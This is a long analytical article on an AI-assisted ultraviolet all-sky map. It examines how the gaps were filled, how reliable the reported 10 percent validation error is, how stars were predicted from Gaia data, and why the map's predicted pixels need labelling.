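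The learned relation was probably the better choice for a teaching map of the whole sky. It is quick to compute, takes its fine detail from existing maps, and is corrected to the average brightness of the regions GALEX observed. Its reported error of about 10 percent is smaller than the spread in published albedo values alone. But a calculation with well-measured stars and dust could be more accurate for a bright cloud deep in the plane, where there are few similar examples.

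The methods can also be combined. Lomeli and colleagues compare their result with a 2024 model by Bianchi, which calculates direct light from the stars in Gaia's catalogue and estimates the diffuse light from its correlation with the 100-micrometre glow. For the ultraviolet map, a program could calculate how much starlight reaches the nearby dust in each direction, as another input to the statistical model. The model could then use the GALEX images to correct errors caused by a wrong albedo or a blurred dust map. It would still have to extrapolate into the plane, but it would have an estimate of the light falling on the dust, which is the quantity that changes most there.

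## The test on hidden regions and its 10% error

To test its predictions, Claude hid some regions that already had ultraviolet measurements from the model, predicted their brightness as if they were gaps, and compared the results with the measurements. According to 赛博禅心, after several rounds of changes the predictions and measurements differed by only about 10 percent, and the eye could hardly tell them apart. That is accurate enough for a picture to show students, but it is weaker evidence about the real gaps, because every hidden region was a place that some telescope had been able to observe.

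### What the 10 percent could mean

赛博禅心 gives the figure without the number, size or location of the hidden regions. The article also leaves out the band, the resolution and the way of averaging the errors, all of which affect what the number means. Here is an invented test with five pixels:

| Measured (photon units) | Predicted (photon units) | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 420 | +5% |
| 500 | 475 | −5% |
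| 800 | 880 | +10% |
| 2,000 | 2,200 | +10% |
| 5,000 | 3,000 | −40% |

The median size of the errors is 10 percent and the mean size is 14 percent. The average is −4 percent if positive and negative errors cancel. The predicted total light is 20 percent too low, because the model's one bad prediction is for the brightest pixel. Any of these numbers could fairly be called the model's error.

Resolution matters because averaging over a larger area reduces random errors. If single pixels have independent errors of 30 percent, averages over nine pixels have errors of 10 percent. A test on blurred images can therefore give a much lower error than a test at the map's full resolution.

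Some of the difference may come from the measurements rather than the model. In the dark field in Virgo, where the brightness is 440 photon units, a 2-arcminute block in a 100-second far-ultraviolet exposure has a counting noise of about 38 units. Murthy's corrections leave a scatter of about 20 units between visits. The combined error is √(38² + 20²), or about 43 units, so even a perfect prediction would differ from the measurement there by about 10 percent. In a cloud of 10,000 units, the counting noise is only about 2 percent, so a 10 percent difference would come almost entirely from the model.

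Errors that affect all GALEX images equally, by contrast, make the model look better than it is. If leftover airglow adds 100 units everywhere, the model learns to predict 100 units too many, and the hidden measurements are too high by the same amount. Because the test compares predictions only with what the telescopes recorded, it would show no error, even though the prediction for the field in Virgo would be almost 30 percent above the real brightness of 340 units.

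An error of 10 percent is also hard to judge without knowing how a simple method would do on the same regions. One simple method is to fill each region with the average brightness of the ring around it. Another is to use the straight-line relation with infrared light from the 2010 GALEX map. If the ring average also came within 12 percent, the regions were easy, and we would learn little from the model's success about how well it uses the infrared and radio data. An error of 10 percent would be impressive if the simple methods were wrong by 40 percent.

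The remark about the eye is weak evidence of accuracy. In a picture with 256 shades on a logarithmic scale from 100 to 10,000 photon units, a 10 percent difference is about five shades, which is hard to see without a sharp edge. People also judge such pictures largely by texture, and a cloud that is too bright can still have a convincing texture.

### Hidden regions close to the training data

Neighbouring parts of the sky tend to have similar brightness, because the same clouds and stars often affect them. Statisticians call this spatial autocorrelation. It makes a hidden region easy to predict if the measurements around it remain in the training data, the examples the model learns from.

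If each hidden region is the size of one GALEX image, a circle with a radius of 0.6 degrees, the average distance from a point inside it to its edge is a third of the radius, or 12 arcminutes. In a long gap 20 degrees wide, the average distance to the nearer edge is a quarter of the width, or 5 degrees. The model would have to predict across an average distance 25 times as large as in its test. A model that only smoothed the surrounding brightness into the hole might pass the test but fail in the gap.

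Another risk is that GALEX's images overlap. If one image of a region is hidden but another stays in the training data, the model is tested on sky it was trained on. To avoid this, the agents would have had to withhold every image of the region or remove the region from the merged map before training.

*Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models* (Ploton and colleagues, 2020) shows how much the choice of test sites can matter. The ecologists used measurements of 11.8 million trees in central Africa to train a model that predicts how much living matter a forest holds from satellite images and environmental data. When they picked the test sites at random, the model appeared to explain 53 percent of the variation. When they withheld whole areas at a time, the share fell to 14 percent. With random test sites, the model could do well by predicting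 the typical value for the surrounding area, which didn't help in areas missing from its training data.

The ultraviolet model probably wouldn't fail this badly, because the ultraviolet and infrared glows come from the same dust, while the forest model had much weaker clues. But the forest example shows that a model can score well on scattered test sites and still have almost no ability to predict a distant one.

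Wadoux and colleagues (2021) argue in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy* that the remedy of withholding whole areas has no basis in statistical theory. A map's accuracy is its average error over the area it covers, and measurements at randomly chosen places in that area give an unbiased estimate of it, whether or not neighbouring places are similar. In their simulation of forest mapping, where they knew the true error, ordinary tests came closer to it than tests that withheld whole areas, which overestimated it. Withholding a large block forces the model to predict far from any data, even if most of the map is close to data.

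This objection applies to part of the ultraviolet map. The slivers between neighbouring GALEX circles are only arcminutes from a measurement, so a test with small hidden regions is fair for them. A test with blocks 20 degrees wide would greatly overstate their errors.

It applies much less to the Galactic plane. Wadoux and colleagues recommend a random sample of the whole area to be mapped, but nobody can sample places that no suitable telescope has observed. They also found that ordinary tests do poorly when the data are strongly clustered, as GALEX's are. Their results therefore suggest caution about a score from randomly hidden parts of the GALEX sky.

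To avoid both extremes, a mapmaker can calculate the distance from each predicted pixel to the nearest measurement, then hide regions of various sizes so that the hidden pixels have the same spread of distances. The slivers and the wide gaps would then each count in proportion to their area.

### Refining the model against the same regions

The 10% error is the result after several rounds of changes. If the agents used the same hidden regions in every round, those regions helped shape the model and were no longer an independent test of it.

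Some of the improvement may then be luck. Suppose someone tries 12 versions of a model, all with a true error of 12 percent, and the choice of hidden regions randomly moves each version's score up or down by about 1.5 points. The best of the 12 scores will be about 9.6 percent on average, so the error will seem to have fallen by a fifth even though no version is better than any other.

The effect in Ménard's project was probably smaller. Versions of one model tend to do well or badly on the same regions, so their scores are not independent. Luck also affects the scores less when there are more regions. If luck moved each score by only 0.3 points, the best of 12 scores would be about 11.5 percent. The project produced more than ten versions of the map, but some of them changed other things, such as the airglow correction.

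Refinement can also fit the model to the test even when chance isn't involved. If the model makes a hidden region at the edge of Orion too faint, an agent might strengthen the glow around hot stars until the region matches. This would be a real improvement if dust near hot stars is generally brighter than the model assumed, but the score would improve even if Orion is unusual and the change is a mistake.

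The standard solution is to divide the hidden regions into two groups before starting. The agents can test on the first group repeatedly while they improve the model, then test on the second once, after the last change, and report that score. 赛博禅心 does not mention such a final group. The agents could still create one by retraining the finished model without some regions that they had never used for testing, but they could not then change its settings.

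### Hidden regions unlike the gaps

Even a careful test on untouched regions can give the wrong number if those regions are easier to predict than the gaps. Take an invented model with an error of 8 percent in clear sky and 30 percent near the Galactic plane. If a tenth of the hidden area lies near the plane, the average error in the test is

*0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × 30% = 10.2%*

If seven-tenths of the unobserved sky lies near the plane, the average error there is

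*0.3 × 8% + 0.7 × 30% = 23.4%*

The same model produces both results. Nothing went wrong in the test, but it averaged over a different mixture of sky.

Murthy's tables of GALEX background readings allow a rough estimate of how much of the unobserved sky lies near the Galactic plane. About 5.5 percent of the readings lie within 10 degrees of the plane, a strip that makes up 17 percent of the sky. If GALEX covered two-thirds of the sky and the number of readings is proportional to the area observed, it observed less than a quarter of this strip, and the rest of the strip would make up about 40 percent of the unobserved sky. In regions hidden at random from the GALEX data, the strip's share would be only about a seventh as large.

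With these proportions, the invented model would have an error of 9.2 percent in the test and about 17 percent in the gaps. The difference is smaller than in the first example, but this calculation sets the boundary at 10 degrees, and thick dust extends well beyond that in many places. Repeated observations of the same fields and data from other telescopes also change the proportions somewhat.

Even the 30 percent figure could be too low for the gaps, which contain more bright stars and more thick dust than the observed fields beside them. A simple trend with distance from the Galactic plane cannot make up for the missing examples, because Hamden and colleagues found that the standard cosecant formula does not fit the far-ultraviolet glow.

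Ménard could learn much about this from the existing test results, without training a new model. He could calculate the error separately for regions with thin and thick dust, and for regions near to and far from hot stars, instead of taking one average. Weighting each error by that class's share of the gaps would give a better estimate of the error in the predicted third. He would also see which classes, if any, have no hidden regions.

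### Harder tests with existing data

A better test would hide large blocks beside the Galactic plane, since they resemble the gaps in size and content. In a square block 20 degrees wide, the average distance to the edge is 3.3 degrees, much closer to the 5 degrees of a wide gap than to the 12 arcminutes of a single GALEX image. The test should hide only the kinds of data that the real gap lacks. For example, if FIMS/SPEAR observed a gap in the far-ultraviolet, a test of the near-ultraviolet prediction can keep the far-ultraviolet data.

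There is room for only a few such blocks, so the result would be imprecise. If five blocks gave errors of 10, 15, 20, 35 and 40 percent, the average would be 24 percent, with an uncertainty of about 6 percentage points. The thousands of pixels inside each block do not reduce this uncertainty, because they share the same stars and clouds and their errors tend to be correlated. The estimate would still be more useful than a precise one measured on the wrong kind of sky.

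Another test would check whether the model can predict values brighter than any in its training data. The agents could withhold the brightest tenth of the observed sky, train on the rest and try to predict the withheld part. A model whose predictions cannot exceed its brightest training example would fail. This is a severe test because the final model does learn from those bright regions. However, the gaps probably contain places that are brighter still.

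Measurements inside the gaps would be better than either. GALEX's late observations of the plane are useful for this in the near-ultraviolet, as long as the agents keep them out of the training data. If the map did not use them at all, anyone can compare them with the predicted pixels now.

In the far-ultraviolet, FIMS/SPEAR offers a much larger test. Its data cover more than two-fifths of the area missing from the GALEX map by Hamden and colleagues, or at least 15 percent of the sky. The agents could train a version of the model without FIMS/SPEAR data, blur its predictions to 10 arcminutes and compare them with the FIMS/SPEAR measurements. FIMS/SPEAR's calibration errors are separate from those of GALEX, so this comparison, unlike one with a hidden GALEX region, could reveal some of the faults that all GALEX images share.

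These tests wouldn't make the final map worse, because the agents can train the final model on all the data once the tests are done. That model should do slightly better than the versions they tested. The only drawback is the extra computing time.

### Checking the uncertainty estimates

Ménard's map includes a layer of uncertainty estimates, which could make up for many of the weaknesses of a single average. A 30 percent error near the plane is much less of a problem if the map gives a 30 percent uncertainty there, because an astronomer would know to treat the value as a rough guide.

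Such estimates are well calibrated if the real errors exceed them as often as they should. If an uncertainty is a standard deviation and the errors follow a bell curve, about 68 percent of the true values lie within one uncertainty of the prediction and 95 percent within two. For each hidden pixel, one calculates

*z = (measured − predicted) / √(u² + m²)*

where u is the uncertainty of the prediction and m that of the measurement. Values of z between −1 and 1 should then make up about 68 percent of the total. Leaving out m would make the model look overconfident in dark sky, where much of the difference is measurement noise.

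A good overall result can hide a bad one in the plane. Suppose that the layer gives an uncertainty of 10 percent everywhere, while the real errors have a standard deviation of 8 percent in clear sky and 30 percent near the plane. Ignoring measurement noise, the shares within one uncertainty would be

| Area | Near the plane | Within one uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Clear sky | none | 79% |
| Galactic plane | all | 26% |
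| Hidden regions | one-tenth | 74% |
| Gaps | seven-tenths | 42% |

A result of 74 percent would suggest that the uncertainties are slightly too large, even though more than half of the errors in the gaps, where people need the uncertainties most, would exceed them. The check is therefore only useful if it covers different kinds of sky separately, like the test of the predictions.

How the agents calculated the uncertainties also matters. A common method is to train several models and measure how much they disagree, which works if the models fail in different ways. In the earlier example of a cloud with an infrared brightness of 50, different types of model gave anything from 1,500 to 15,000 photon units, a spread wide enough to show that the prediction is uncertain. But ten decision trees would all give about 1,500, so the estimated uncertainty would be small even if the real brightness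 were 5,000.

Astronomers would also need to know how errors combine over many pixels. If each pixel has an uncertainty of 20 percent and the errors are independent, the average over a cloud of 100 pixels is uncertain by only 2 percent. If the pixels share the same error, as when a misplaced star makes the whole cloud too bright, the average is uncertain by the full 20 percent. The uncertainty of each pixel alone does not distinguish these cases. Astronomers could learn more by measuring how much the cloud's total brightness varies across a set of alternative maps, all consistent with the data. The large hidden blocks would also help, because astronomers could compare the error of a whole cloud with the errors of its pixels.

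### The telescopes that could observe the gaps

Two planned telescopes could check the predictions directly. One of them, NASA's $590 million UVEX (Ultraviolet Explorer) mission, has just passed a key review and can now proceed towards a launch in January 2031, according to Faleti (2026), in *NASA's Upcoming UVEX Space Telescope Advances toward New Era of Ultraviolet Astronomy*. Caltech (2026), which leads the mission, expects it to observe stars, galaxies and powerful cosmic explosions.

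UVEX is due to survey the whole sky in the near- and far-ultraviolet during a two-year main mission. Gough (2026), in *NASA's New UV Space Telescope Will Launch in 2031*, quotes a white paper in which the mission's scientists say the survey will be 50 times deeper than GALEX's in the near-ultraviolet and 100 times deeper in the far-ultraviolet. These are gains of about 4.2 and 5 magnitudes, respectively. GALEX's all-sky survey reached roughly magnitude 20, so UVEX should reach about 24 in the near-ultraviolet and 25 in the far-ultraviolet. If UVEX launches on time in 2031, its main mission will end in about 2033.

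UVEX's coverage matters more than its depth for studying the diffuse glow. Detecting fainter stars and galaxies helps astronomers separate them from the glow, but it doesn't remove zodiacal light or determine the zero level. UVEX will therefore test the predictions best in bright regions, where an error of 100 photon units hardly matters. These regions include most of the places where the model's predictions are least certain.

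The white paper also includes plans for repeated surveys of the Large and Small Magellanic Clouds. GALEX has only near-ultraviolet data for their central regions, so the new observations could test far-ultraviolet predictions where there are many young, hot stars. The test would be demanding because the dust there differs from the Milky Way's, and the relation was learned mostly from nearby dust.

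Israel's ULTRASAT satellite could provide a partial check several years earlier. Shvartzvald and colleagues (2024) give its launch date as 2027 in *ULTRASAT*. It is designed mainly to find exploding stars and other objects that change quickly, so it has a field of view of 204 square degrees. About 200 such fields would cover the whole sky, compared with tens of thousands for GALEX. The team also plans an all-sky image more than ten times deeper than GALEX's.

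ULTRASAT covers only 230 to 290 nanometres, so it cannot test the far-ultraviolet predictions. Its range overlaps with just the longer half of GALEX's near-ultraviolet band, so a comparison would need an assumption about the light's colour. But it will orbit about 36,000 kilometres up, in geostationary orbit, above nearly all of the airglow that affected GALEX's measurements. It could therefore help set the near-ultraviolet zero level as well as test the predicted pixels.

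Both telescopes would avoid the problem of repeated refinement, because nobody can adjust a model to measurements that do not exist yet. The test only works if Ménard keeps an unchanged, dated copy of the 2026 map and its uncertainties. Later versions will presumably use the new data and be more accurate, but they could not show how well the original model predicted the sky.

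## Estimating the ultraviolet light of 100 million stars

The predicted background contains only diffuse light, so Claude added the stars separately. It used visible-light measurements from Gaia, which recorded the positions, distances and brightnesses of nearly two billion stars. 网易's headline gives the number of added stars as 119 million. In 赛博禅心's account, this step comes after the test on hidden regions, so the 10 percent error applies only to the background. The article gives no error for the stars.

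It also doesn't specify which Gaia data release the map used. The data probably came from Data Release 3, which IT之家 credits for the visible-light picture in Ménard's post. Data Release 4 came out on 2 December 2026, according to PBS News' *Billions of stars are revealed in latest map of the Milky Way* (2026). That was nearly eight weeks after the ultraviolet map. The new release draws on half the observations from Gaia's 11 years, as ESA's *Gaia unveils two-billion-star map of our galaxy and beyond* reports, and could improve a later version of the map.

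Data Release 3 contains brightnesses in three broad bands for most of its stars and low-resolution spectra for a smaller number. The star layer has 119 million stars, close to the 130 million spectra used for the dust map described in Gizmodo's *Astronomers Just Created the Most Detailed 3D Map of Cosmic Dust Yet*, so the agents may have used the spectra too. But they could also have reached such a number by leaving out faint stars. The spectra cover 330 to 1,050 nanometres, according to *Stellar Loci. IX. Estimation of Stellar Parameters from CSST-like Photometry* (2025), and the near-ultraviolet band ends at 283 nanometres, so every ultraviolet value derived from Gaia is an extrapolation.

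### From visible colour to ultraviolet brightness

Hot stars are bluer than cool ones, so a star's colour or spectrum gives an estimate of its temperature. Computer models of stars, or real stars that both Gaia and GALEX measured, then give the ultraviolet brightness that goes with this temperature. Gaia's distance places the star in a three-dimensional dust map, which gives the amount of dust in front of it. In magnitudes, the standard calculation is

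*ultraviolet = visible + C + (R − 3.1) × E(B−V)*

where C is how much fainter a dust-free star of this type looks in the ultraviolet than in visible light. R is the dimming in the ultraviolet band per magnitude of reddening, E(B−V). The formula subtracts 3.1, the dimming in visible light, because Gaia's measurement already includes it. For a star at 20,000 K, C is about −0.2 in the far-ultraviolet. If its visible magnitude is 12, its reddening is 0.3 and R is 8, its far-ultraviolet magnitude is 12 − 0.2 + 4.9 × 0.3, or about 13.3.

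A small error in a star's temperature causes a large error in its predicted ultraviolet light. A blackbody is an idealised object whose light depends only on its temperature. Overestimating the temperature of a 6,000 K blackbody by 180 K, with its visible brightness held fixed, raises its predicted far-ultraviolet light by 38 percent and its near-ultraviolet light by 19 percent. Temperature errors of this size are normal. Zhang and Yuan (2022), in *Empirical Temperature- and Extinction-dependent Extinction Coefficients*, give a typical accuracy of 150 K for temperatures from LAMOST, a Chinese telescope that takes more detailed spectra than Gaia.

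The prediction also needs the star's metal content, because elements heavier than helium absorb much of the near-ultraviolet light. *Stellar Loci. VII. Photometric Metallicities of 5 Million FGK Stars* (2023) uses this effect to estimate metal content from GALEX and Gaia brightnesses. The fits in *The Ultraviolet Extinction in the GALEX Bands* (2018) imply that a 6,000 K star with a third of the Sun's metal content is about half a magnitude brighter in the near-ultraviolet, relative to blue light, than a star at the same temperature with the Sun's metal content.

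### How errors in the dust affect the prediction

Suppose that astronomers know how much ultraviolet light a star gives off and how far away it is, so that only the dust is uncertain. With R = 8, an error of 0.05 in the reddening changes the predicted brightness by 0.4 magnitudes, a factor of

*10^(0.4 × 8 × 0.05) ≈ 1.45*

The prediction is 45 percent too bright if the assumed reddening is too low and 31 percent too faint if it is too high.

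A prediction that starts from the star's visible brightness is less sensitive to errors in the reddening, because the formula then uses R − 3.1 instead of R. The same error of 0.05 magnitudes changes the result by only 25 percent. But if the temperature comes from the star's colour, the reddening affects it too. Overestimating the reddening by 0.05 magnitudes makes a 6,000 K star seem bluer, and so about 180 K hotter, than it is. For a blackbody, the extra ultraviolet light from the higher temperature slightly outweighs the extra dimming, and the far-ultraviolet prediction comes out about 10 percent too bright.

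This cancellation is weaker for hot stars, because their visible colour hardly changes with temperature. The same mistake can raise the estimated temperature of a 20,000 K star to about 25,000 K, which makes the far-ultraviolet prediction about 40 percent too bright.

R is also uncertain. Wall, Kilic and colleagues (2019), in *GALEX Absolute Calibration and Extinction Coefficients Based on White Dwarfs*, measured it using more than 600 white dwarfs in each band, all more than 250 parsecs away. They calculated how bright each star should be without dust and compared this with the GALEX measurement. Their far-ultraviolet value agrees with Bianchi's calculation for typical Milky Way dust, but their near-ultraviolet value is lower. *Empirical extinction coefficients for the GALEX, SDSS, 2MASS and WISE passbands* (2013) reports a much lower far-ultraviolet value, based mostly on Sun-like stars,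 but with large uncertainties.

| Source | Basis | Far-ultraviolet R | Near-ultraviolet R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bianchi | models of hot stars, Milky Way dust | 8.06 | 7.95 |
| Wall and colleagues | white dwarfs | 8.01 | 6.79 |
| *The Ultraviolet Extinction in the GALEX Bands* | measured colour changes, converted with 4.1 for blue light | 7.49 | 7.87 |
| *Empirical extinction coefficients for the GALEX, SDSS, 2MASS and WISE passbands* | mostly Sun-like stars | 4.37–4.89 | 7.06–7.24 |

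A value of about 8 therefore works well for hot stars in the far-ultraviolet. In the near-ultraviolet, using 7.95 instead of 6.79 changes the predicted brightness by a factor of 1.7 at a reddening of 0.5.

One reason for the disagreement is that the near-ultraviolet band is about 100 nanometres wide and includes 217.5 nanometres, where Milky Way dust absorbs especially strongly. The total dimming depends on how much of the source's light lies near that wavelength. *Outside-in Shrinking of the Star-forming Disk of Dwarf Irregular Galaxies* (2011) gives an R of about 8.2 for a galaxy that forms stars steadily and 7.5 for a population of stars seven billion years old. R also falls as the dust gets thicker, because more of the remaining light is at wavelengths that the dust absorbs less.

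Zhang and Yuan therefore let R vary with temperature and reddening, using measurements of up to 5 million stars. Their values are mostly valid between 4,000 and 10,000 K and for a reddening of up to 0.5. This covers most of Gaia's stars, but not the hottest ones or those behind the thick dust of the Galactic plane. The dust also differs from place to place. In Wall and colleagues' sample, R varies between stars with a standard deviation of about 3. Measurement error accounts for part of this spread, but they conclude that no single value suits every line of sight.

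In the plane, where the dust lies along the line of sight can matter more than R. A two-dimensional map gives the total dust in each direction, including any behind the star. If the total reddening is 1 but only half of the dust is in front of the star, using the total makes the far-ultraviolet prediction almost ten times too faint. A three-dimensional map avoids this error if the distances are good, but a 10 percent error at a reddening of 2 still changes the prediction by a factor of about 2.5.

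### How closely predictions match GALEX

*Massive Acquisition of Ultraviolet Color Excess Information from GALEX and UVOT Bands* provides the closest published estimate of the error in such predictions. The study measured how much dust had reddened each star by comparing its observed colour, between an ultraviolet band and Gaia's red band, with the colour expected without dust. The typical uncertainty was 0.21 magnitudes in the near-ultraviolet and 0.30 in the far-ultraviolet, or about 21 and 32 percent. A prediction for the map needs the same dust-free colour, so its error should be similar before adding the error from dust. For a star whose reddening is uncertain by 0.05, dust would add a far-ultraviolet error of 0.25 magnitudes, making the combined error √(0.30² + 0.25²), or about 0.39 magnitudes (43 percent).

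These figures apply to stars that GALEX detected, which are a small and unusual sample in the far-ultraviolet. The accompanying data set, by Mingxu Sun, has Gaia colours for 92 million stars, near-ultraviolet colours for 11.6 million and far-ultraviolet colours for only 65,531. *Predicting photospheric UV emission from stellar evolutionary models* (2024) reports that the GALEX sample is seriously incomplete below 6,000 K in the far-ultraviolet and incomplete below 3,500 K in the near-ultraviolet, because only the stars brightest in the ultraviolet were detected.

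A model trained only on detected stars would therefore overestimate the brightness of cool stars. In a hypothetical example, a group of stars has an average far-ultraviolet magnitude of 21, with a standard deviation of 1. GALEX's all-sky survey, with a limit of 19.9, would detect about one in seven of them, and those would average 19.4. The model would predict a brightness more than four times the true average.

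The agents could reduce this bias by also training the model on non-detections, which show that a star is fainter than the limit. They would have to exclude sources observed while the far-ultraviolet detector was off, because those observations don't show how bright a source is in the far ultraviolet. Bianchi and colleagues explain that GALEX's database gives a far-ultraviolet magnitude of −999 both for these sources and for those too faint to measure.

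GALEX also undercounted the light from very bright stars. According to Bianchi and colleagues, the undercount reached 10 percent at 109 counts per second in the far-ultraviolet and 311 in the near-ultraviolet, far below the safety limits. Astronomers can recover the true brightness from these measurements only up to a point. A model trained on the uncorrected values would learn to predict too little ultraviolet light for bright, hot stars.

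Ménard could measure the star layer's error directly with existing catalogues. *Matched photometric catalogs of GALEX UV sources with Gaia DR2* (Bianchi and Shiao, 2020) pairs GALEX's sources with Gaia's, so he could withhold some pairs from training and compare predictions with measurements. For the bright hot stars that GALEX avoided, he could use the TD-1 catalogue, whose values may be better than any prediction.

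### Stars with unexpected ultraviolet light

The ultraviolet light of some stars would remain hard to predict even with perfect visible-light data. For example, a white dwarf at 20,000 K, with 1.3 percent of the Sun's radius, can orbit a Sun-like star so closely that Gaia records the pair as one object. If both stars are treated as blackbodies, the white dwarf adds about half a percent to the Sun-like star's visible light and about a third to its near-ultraviolet light. In the far-ultraviolet, the pair is about 17 times as bright as the Sun-like star alone.

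Red giants are an even clearer case, because their surfaces give off almost no far-ultraviolet light. According to *Stellar Loci X* (2026), far-ultraviolet detections of red giants usually come from a hot companion or from magnetic activity. The paper's sample had 270 sources with such detections, 58 of them reliable. A prediction based on the giant's colour would greatly underestimate the far-ultraviolet brightness of all these stars.

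Cool stars can also produce ultraviolet light themselves. Their magnetic fields heat a thin layer of gas above the surface, called the chromosphere, which emits strongly at certain ultraviolet wavelengths. In stars cooler than the Sun, these emission lines supply most of the light in both GALEX bands, according to *Predicting Lyman-alpha and Mg II Fluxes from K and M Dwarfs* (2014). The amount depends on how active the star is, which can't be determined from its visible colour. *HAZMAT. V. The Ultraviolet and X-ray Evolution of K Stars* (2019) found that the excess ultraviolet light of K stars, which are somewhat cooler than the Sun, decreases with age, and does so faster in the far-ultraviolet. Knowing a star's age can therefore improve the prediction, but the age of a single cool star is hard to determine.

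A hot star behind dust can look like a cooler star with no dust. A star at 20,000 K with a reddening of 0.2 has about the same visible colour as a dust-free star at 9,700 K. If the two also have the same visible brightness, the hotter one is about 11 times as bright in the far-ultraviolet, even after the dust dims it. Gaia's distance measurements help tell them apart, because a hydrogen-burning star at 20,000 K gives off several times as much visible light as one at 9,700 K.

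Errors in the estimates for hot stars affect the overall map most, because cooler stars supply almost none of the far-ultraviolet starlight in the calculation by Lomeli and colleagues. Most of the 100 million added stars are probably cool, so underestimating an active one's brightness by a factor of ten hardly changes the far-ultraviolet map. The same error would be serious for an astronomer who looked up that particular star.

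### Measured glow and predicted stars in one pixel

赛博禅心 says Claude laid the stars over the filled-in background, but doesn't say whether it added them across the whole sky or only in the gaps. GALEX's images already contain stars, so adding predicted ones would count their light twice. If the agents first removed the stars to isolate the diffuse glow, as Murthy did, they had to put them back using either GALEX's measurements or the predictions from Gaia. The rule that GALEX measurements take precedence suggests the agents used measured starlight wherever GALEX had observed, but the rule may apply only to the background.

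Even if the map uses predicted stars only in the gaps, some pixels probably combine measured diffuse light with predicted starlight. If the agents filled far-ultraviolet gaps with FIMS/SPEAR's map of diffuse light, which excludes stars, the starlight in those pixels most likely came from the Gaia predictions.

A star with an unexpected ultraviolet brightness could show whether the agents used predicted or measured values in the areas that GALEX observed. Wall and colleagues predicted a far-ultraviolet magnitude of 16.92 for the white dwarf WD0037−006, but GALEX measured 15.46, which is nearly four times as bright. At the measured brightness, the star would give off about five times as much light as the diffuse glow in a pixel 3.4 arcminutes wide in dark sky, so anyone could check which value the map contains.

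Combining measured and predicted light also affects the uncertainty. If a pixel has a measured glow of 1,000 photon units with an error of 50, and a predicted star adds 3,000 with an error of 900, the total is 4,000 with an error of about 900. Most of the light and nearly all of the uncertainty come from the prediction, so labeling the pixel "measured" would be misleading.

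## Labelling predicted pixels

Ménard put the pixel labels and uncertainty estimates in layers separate from the colour picture of the sky. The picture has no boundary between measured and predicted areas, so people who see only the picture cannot tell which parts a telescope observed.

### What users receive

Ménard's post opens with an interactive picture that lets a viewer compare the sky in ultraviolet, visible and infrared light. The caption links to a separate page of his Johns Hopkins website, which has the labels and uncertainties. The caption refers readers to the post for the method and doesn't mention downloadable data files, code or a scientific paper. The two Chinese reports, by 赛博禅心 and IT之家, don't mention them either. *UV-Himmel 🌌 Claude Science kartiert, was Ihr Auge nie sieht* (Schock, 2026), a report on a German smart-home website, also doesn't mention them.

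An astronomer could use an image of the labels to check whether a particular cloud lies in a predicted area, but would need the labels as data to leave all predicted pixels out of a calculation. Repeating the prediction with different settings would also require the code. Claude Science stores the code and conversation behind each figure, so Ménard could publish much of this without writing it up from scratch.

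The tables for Murthy's GALEX maps, hosted in the MAST archive, give the final brightness of each binned pixel along with his estimates of its airglow and zodiacal light. A published paper describes the method. An astronomer with a better airglow formula can therefore add Murthy's correction back and subtract a new one, which would be impossible if the tables contained only the final values.

The uncertainty layer does not replace the labels, even if its values are right. For example, a predicted cloud might have a brightness of 5,000 photon units with a stated uncertainty of 10 percent, while a measured dark field has 440 units with an airglow error of 100 units, or 23 percent. An astronomer who kept only pixels with uncertainties below 15 percent would keep the prediction and discard the measurement.

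A two-value label also fails when a user combines pixels. The picture in the post is 2,400 pixels wide, so each pixel near the centre covers about 9 arcminutes. Some of the slivers between neighbouring GALEX images are narrower than that, so a single pixel can contain both measured and predicted data. Suppose a pixel combines three measured map cells of 500 photon units each with one predicted cell of 4,500. The predicted cell then supplies three-quarters of the light from a quarter of the area. A layer giving the predicted share of each pixel's light would handle this case, as well as pixels where a predicted star lies on a measured background.

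### What a teacher loses without the labels

According to the introduction to Ménard's post, students will be able to see the rich structure of the Milky Way in detail. The large shapes in the predicted areas are probably right, and a cloud that is 30 percent too bright would not mislead a student who is learning that dust scatters starlight. For this purpose, a teacher loses very little by showing the picture without the labels.

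The one exception is the lesson in which Ménard compares the sky at different wavelengths. In the predicted areas, the ultraviolet picture is itself derived from other wavelengths, so if a student switches between ultraviolet and infrared and sees that the clouds match, the match is a result of how the model works. The match is mostly real elsewhere, so the student hasn't learned anything badly wrong. But a teacher who wants to use the comparison as evidence should choose a measured region, and needs the labels to find one.

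### How an astronomer can recover the model's own assumption

An astronomer might plot the new map's ultraviolet values for the whole Galactic plane against an infrared map to test whether ultraviolet light follows infrared light there as it does elsewhere. The test is circular if those ultraviolet values are predicted.

A simple model makes the problem easy to see. Suppose that it filled the gaps using the straight-line fit for the far-ultraviolet from *Mapping the Diffuse Ultraviolet Sky with the Galaxy Evolution Explorer*, the paper on the 2010 GALEX map:

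*predicted ultraviolet = 106 + 302x*

where x is the infrared brightness in MJy/sr. At x = 10 it would give 3,126 photon units, and at x = 20 it would give 6,146. The astronomer now calculates the slope from these two values:

*(6,146 − 3,126) / (20 − 10) = 302*

The slope of 302 is the number that went into the model. All the other predicted pixels lie on the same line, so the correlation is exactly 1. If the real slope in the plane were 100, the astronomer would still find 302, because the calculation used no ultraviolet measurements from the plane.

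A correlation of exactly 1 would make most astronomers suspicious. Ménard's model is harder to catch out because it also uses visible and radio data. With infrared brightness x and hydrogen h as inputs, a simple version would be

*predicted ultraviolet = p + qx + rh*

where p, q and r are constants learned from the observed sky. Plotted against infrared brightness alone, these predictions have a slope of q plus r times the slope of hydrogen against infrared. They also scatter around the line, because hydrogen and infrared light do not match perfectly. The scatter looks like the natural variation in a real measurement, but it comes entirely from the radio map.

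The astronomer therefore only partly recovers the model's relation. If the model also used ultraviolet measurements from the edges of a gap, the predicted pixels contain some real information about ultraviolet light, but it comes from measured pixels the astronomer already has.

People are more likely to make a milder version of this mistake by using the whole map and ignoring the labels. To estimate the effect, suppose that the real correlation is 0.82, as in the 2010 map, and that the predicted third lies exactly on the average line:

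| Pixels used | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Measured only | 0.82 |
| Whole map, same spread of infrared brightness everywhere | 0.87 |
| Whole map, spread three times as wide in the predicted third | 0.96 |

The bottom row is probably more realistic than the middle one, because infrared brightness varies much more near the Galactic plane than far from it. An astronomer who got 0.96 might conclude that dust explains nearly all of the diffuse ultraviolet light, which is disputed.

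The results would also look more precise than they are. Even in the middle row, the usual formula gives a slope error a third smaller than for the measured pixels alone. On a logarithmic scale, half of this reduction comes from having more pixels and half from the reduced scatter, and neither comes from new observations.

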